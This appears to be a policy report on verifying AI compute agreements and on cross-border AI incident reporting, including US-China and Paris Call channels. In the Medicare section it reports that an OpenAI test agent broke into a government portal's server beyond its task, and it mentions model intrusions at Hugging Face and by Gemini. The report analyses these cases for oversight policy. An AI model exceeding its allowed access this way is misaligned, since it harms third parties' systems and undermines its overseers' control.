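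If the host government agreed, inspectors could start visiting declared sites almost immediately to count chips and install cameras. Remote checks are less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video tours, in which the auditor directs the person holding the camera, and tests of how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. This can show that a chip hasn't been moved to another continent, provided nobody has stolen the secret key that identifies it. Governments could try these methods now to enforce export controls, without waiting for a treaty.

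Some of the people working on a secret project may also reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Potential informants in an authoritarian state would probably need asylum for their families as well. Such programmes should work better against a company with thousands of employees than against a small military project with carefully chosen staff.

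National intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to monitor its data centres. But an agency that learns of a violation may be unable to prove it to other governments, especially if doing so would expose its source.

### How the layers cover for one another

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer, once fully built, to be enough to verify compliance on its own, so an agreement could survive the failure of one.

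If the operator of a declared data centre compromises the chips to falsify its records, the chip logs are worthless, but the network tap separately records what went in and out. If the tap misses something, the power meter may still detect the pattern of power use typical of training. An operator would probably need help from several engineers to defeat all three, and any of them could report it or contradict the others in an interview. For an undeclared site, the verifier has to depend much more on chip records, informants and intelligence.

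The protection these layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same violation 2.7% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, that figure can be as high as 30%. A hidden data centre defeats taps and meters together, and a state that wants to cheat will look for this kind of shared weakness. Nobody has measured how independent the six layers would be against a determined government, so multiplying their failure rates would not give a reliable estimate.

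Every additional layer also gives outsiders another way to learn secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could concentrate information and power. They recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of computing, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### What is ready and what isn't

| Method | State in late 2026 | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
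| Site inspections and cameras | Usable now, with the host's permission | Could begin almost immediately |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | Little preparation, but uncertain effectiveness |
| Rerunning a model's answers | Working software, with a pilot under way | Checking is faster than generating the original answer |
| Power and current sensors | Simulations and single-chip experiments | Large-scale tests still to come |
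| Fingerprinting all of a site's traffic | Detailed design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
| Tamper-proof monitors added to existing chips | Proposed design | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Shared facility for rerunning secret work | Unbuilt | Needs an early start |
| New counters built into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread |

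Two pilots should give better evidence. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' rerun method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These safeguards matter because both firms have an interest in showing that verification works. Still, a test that one government pays for may not convince a rival government, which is why the Joint Verification Experiment had each side measure the other's nuclear explosions.

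The two broadest surveys of the field differ mainly in their expectations about what states will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that verifying many agreements was probably feasible even at very short notice, although most of the methods they examined needed years of research. But Harack and colleagues thought rules on data centres would have to wait for that research.

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about the near term because they thought inspectors' access could often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assumed that states would also have to check military and intelligence work without exposing it, which they thought would require better technology. If both are right, the United States and China could verify an agreement next year only by accepting inspections that they would probably find intolerable. Waiting for less intrusive equipment makes sense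 only if somebody is paying to develop it. The two surveys are not fully independent, since Scher helped write both.

A cruder solution, already available, is to switch off chips that nobody can monitor well. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require operators to do this, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power far more easily than they can tell what it is calculating. The rule would also give a country a good reason to accept better monitoring, because it could then switch its chips back on.

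### If dangerous projects need fewer chips

All of these rules depend on dangerous AI work needing many chips. Better algorithms could reduce the number needed. If a forbidden project needs 80,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it will need 10,000 after three years, which is about the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. Developers may also learn to spread one training run efficiently over many small sites.

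Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of an agreement would fail first as the necessary amount of computing fell. Finding hidden sites would fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring known sites would cost more but could still work, because inspectors would watch the same chips for smaller violations. Tracking new chips would also remain practical for some time, since only a few companies can make them.

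Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had discovered about half of these improvements using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Harack and colleagues thought verification would be workable even with rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites, provided it covered small data centres as well as large ones. Covering small sites would make an agreement more expensive and more intrusive, and it wouldn't solve the problem of finding undeclared ones.

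Scher points out that many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model. Researchers therefore need bigger tests to find out which ones are useful, and bigger tests are easier to detect. Limits on chips would slow this work even if they couldn't stop the first experiments.

Governments could also restrict the research itself. Scher lists 28 ways to support such a ban, including resident auditors, automated reviews of a company's code and checks on papers before publication. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so monitoring them is at least conceivable. He informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because companies and investors tend to obey the law.

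That guess is highly speculative, and AI may soon do much of the research itself. Copies of an AI system are easier to hide than people, but monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. Many people would object to government inspectors reading scientists' work before publication, even if they supported limits on the largest training runs.

An agreement based on chips is therefore much better suited to stopping large training runs in the next few years than to stopping progress indefinitely. The 590 chips that might escape notice at a large monitored site are far too few to train today's best models in a reasonable time. But they are more than 70 times the number researchers needed for half of the improvements Scher describes, and such improvements reduce how many chips the next project will need.

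## Incident reports and crisis channels

Meters and network taps can show whether a data centre is keeping to an agreed limit, but not whether an AI agent got into a foreign hospital's computers by accident, so somebody has to warn that country's government. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese system, the developer would first have to notice and then tell officials in Washington, who would decide whether to contact Beijing. The message would have to reach someone there who had the authority to act and a way to check that it was true.

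In 2026 a developer sent a warning directly to an Australian agency rather than through Washington, but it took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file.

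The portal held no individual patient records, and ministers called the impact minor, but the delay angered them more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had documented it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
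| From then until OpenAI's first email to Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to about September 19 | 9 |

More than half the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in. The company found it only by searching records of billions of old test and training runs, in a review it began after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Australia's security agencies had also missed the intrusion, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why.

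OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false warning would have wasted officials' time and embarrassed the company. But the security hole was still there in mid-September, and an attacker could have used it while OpenAI investigated. A short provisional warning in August would have let Australia close the portal.

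The email went to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox, and confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on September 15. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about it nine days after the email was sent. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they did.

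Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's choice of mailbox unacceptable. The mailbox would have suited an outside researcher who had found a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent. However, OpenAI was not at fault for the days the agency took to pass the warning up. Mengesha and colleagues had pointed out that incident laws don't identify an official who can receive a report and act on it, and OpenAI apparently didn't know of one to call in Australia.

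Services Australia could test for the flaw itself, but it couldn't as easily establish what the agent had done. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government wasn't confident it knew until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22. The directorate also helped with a forensic investigation, so Australia didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

### What developers must report, and to whom

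Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones.

| Rules | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other limits for other harms | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
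| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical safety incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have applied during the first 54 days in the Australian case. They also cover only some incidents. Under the California law, for instance, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that exposed health statistics probably wouldn't qualify.

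The reports also go to the wrong place for this purpose. A developer in San Francisco reports to California, which may pass the information to the federal government but doesn't have to. None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to warn a foreign country when the harm occurs there.

Other countries are mostly no better prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It found particular weaknesses in exchanging warnings across borders and practising for emergencies.

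China already has guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Its national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. An official in Beijing and one in Sacramento could therefore disagree about whether the same incident was serious enough to report.

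### What a report can cost

Albanese said the Australian inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told staff at other companies to expect similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

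Both companies had publicly described break-ins by their models, and those descriptions gave investigators an obvious place to start. The FTC may have good reasons to investigate, and a company that misled its customers about safety shouldn't escape the consequences by disclosing a different problem. But other developers will notice that a subpoena can follow a disclosure.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 10 in legal bills, penalties and lost business, while getting caught hiding one costs 40. A developer that cares only about money will report the incident only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If the government reduces the cost of reporting from 10 to 2, the developer will report whenever the chance is above 5%. Governments can also increase the penalty for hiding incidents, but this has less effect when they rarely find hidden incidents.

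Australia had not noticed the Medicare break-in, so OpenAI may have thought exposure was unlikely. The company reported it anyway, which is some evidence of good faith, although an employee might have revealed the break-in later. Google said nothing about Gemini's intrusions until a newspaper asked about them.

### How aviation gets pilots to own up

American aviation faced a similar problem in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

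The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff can phone a pilot with questions before they remove the identifying details and publish the lessons. The system has since collected more than two million reports.

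The FAA promises not to use these reports as grounds for punishment. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will normally waive the penalty if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, sent NASA a report within ten days, and had not committed another violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

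The EU Code offers developers weaker protection. Reporting an incident under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop a regulator from using the report to look for evidence.

Copying the FAA's rules exactly wouldn't work well for AI. Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot because thousands of others might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies could have sent hundreds of agents into Hugging Face. An anonymous report also wouldn't help a victim that needs the developer's records to repair its systems. Because unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, the FAA's exceptions might exclude the incidents governments most want to hear about.

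A better arrangement for AI would require the developer to warn the victim by name, and would bar regulators from using a prompt and complete warning as evidence against the developer. Regulators could still investigate using other evidence, and could punish a late or misleading report severely. Someone outside the enforcement agency could publish the technical lessons. This would let some careless companies off lightly, but that seems acceptable in exchange for learning about break-ins that nobody else has noticed.

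### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Even with better domestic reporting, a warning about an American agent in a Chinese system would have to get from Washington to Beijing. In November 2023 the two governments first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a possible reason, which is that China treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a way to manage security risks.

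The Trump administration revived the idea in 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments then published what they had agreed.

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American text, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The next exchange in the dialogue is to take place "by November 2026." China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel, but calls the technology AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026."

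The American text adds that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." China's list of agreed points doesn't include this. The White House seems to use the new term for AI in general, so the difference may not matter much. But if an official took "super intelligence" to mean only systems far beyond human ability, the channel would cover none of the incidents of 2026.

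The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident or specifies how quickly one government must inform the other, who will send and receive the messages, or what developers must do.

Experts interviewed by VOA differed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

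A low reporting threshold would give both sides regular practice, but it could also make important warnings easier to miss and reveal more about each country's models. One solution would be for technical staff to exchange reports of minor incidents routinely and send only the worst incidents to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

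The role of developers is equally unsettled. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff assigned to the channel. Without such rules, a White House official with a direct line to Beijing could still learn from the Chinese about a break-in by an American AI agent.

### Checking a message from a rival

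If Washington did send a warning, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government might also claim an accident after someone discovered its deliberate attack. The message would be more useful if it included the times of the intrusion, the network addresses involved and the method the agent used, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own logs.

Matching logs would show that the Americans had described the intrusion accurately, but not that it was unintended. Stopping the agent immediately and helping to repair the damage would be better evidence that it was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would lose whatever it had gained by doing so. A warning sent before China noticed anything would be even stronger evidence.

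But the same details could help a rival. An explanation of how an agent escaped its test environment might reveal what an unreleased model can do and where a developer's security is weak. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information. President Trump was already reluctant to share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

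### Shenzhen, chips and copied models

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI, though Trump said they hadn't discussed a specific definition of superintelligence. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

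The summit continued discussion of the subject but did not fill the gaps in the September texts. News accounts of it mention no threshold for incidents, no named contacts and no duties for developers.

Two disputes make progress harder. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation groundless. Officials who believe a rival is systematically copying their country's models will hesitate to send it a technical account of how one of those models escaped.

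### A useful habit or a symbol

Supporters of the channel don't claim that it shows trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that it only requires both sides to admit that they share weaknesses. In his view, named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

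Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, suggested September's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but still thought talks could help each side understand the dangers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was more sceptical, warning before the talks began that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process." Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, called the channel an easy step but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. He expected companies on both sides to keep racing whatever their governments agreed.

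The sceptics are right about the September texts, since an unnamed official with no agreed duty to call can easily decide not to. But the two sides could still develop a habit of communicating, starting with very small exchanges. At their next meeting, each could describe one recent incident that is already public and explain how its developers found it. Neither would give away much, and both would learn whether the other's officials could answer technical questions. Like the notices of military exercises after Helsinki, these exchanges would reveal little about anyone's intentions, but negotiators could build on them.

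### Lines that nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum setting up a hotline and specifying its equipment, cable route and backup radio link. The line opened on August 30, 1963. It carried typed messages because leaders speaking by phone through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other. Each side supplied the tapes that encrypted its own messages, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes.

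The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his explanation with what the aircraft did.

The line between Washington and Beijing has not always worked so well. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, and Beijing refused. The Chinese defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

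By 2023 the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link for 15 years, so the equipment wasn't the problem. China apparently regarded taking the call as a favour that the United States had not earned. It could treat a warning about AI the same way, especially during an argument over chips. Operators tested the Moscow hotline every hour, but those tests couldn't show whether a leader would answer.

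It might help to separate receiving a warning from agreeing to a conversation. Technical staff could have standing permission to accept and acknowledge a message without political approval, and could start checking it while their leaders decided how to respond. In September the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." The memorandum could help if soldiers were the first to notice an intruding agent, but only if they and the officials running the AI channel passed messages to each other.

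### The Paris Call

The Next Web reported that a broader group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate."

The Paris Call brings developers and governments into one arrangement, which the US-China texts don't do. If all the signatories named someone to receive alerts at any hour, a developer would no longer have to send its warning to a public mailbox. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could spend 29 days validating the facts and still argue that it had kept its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.
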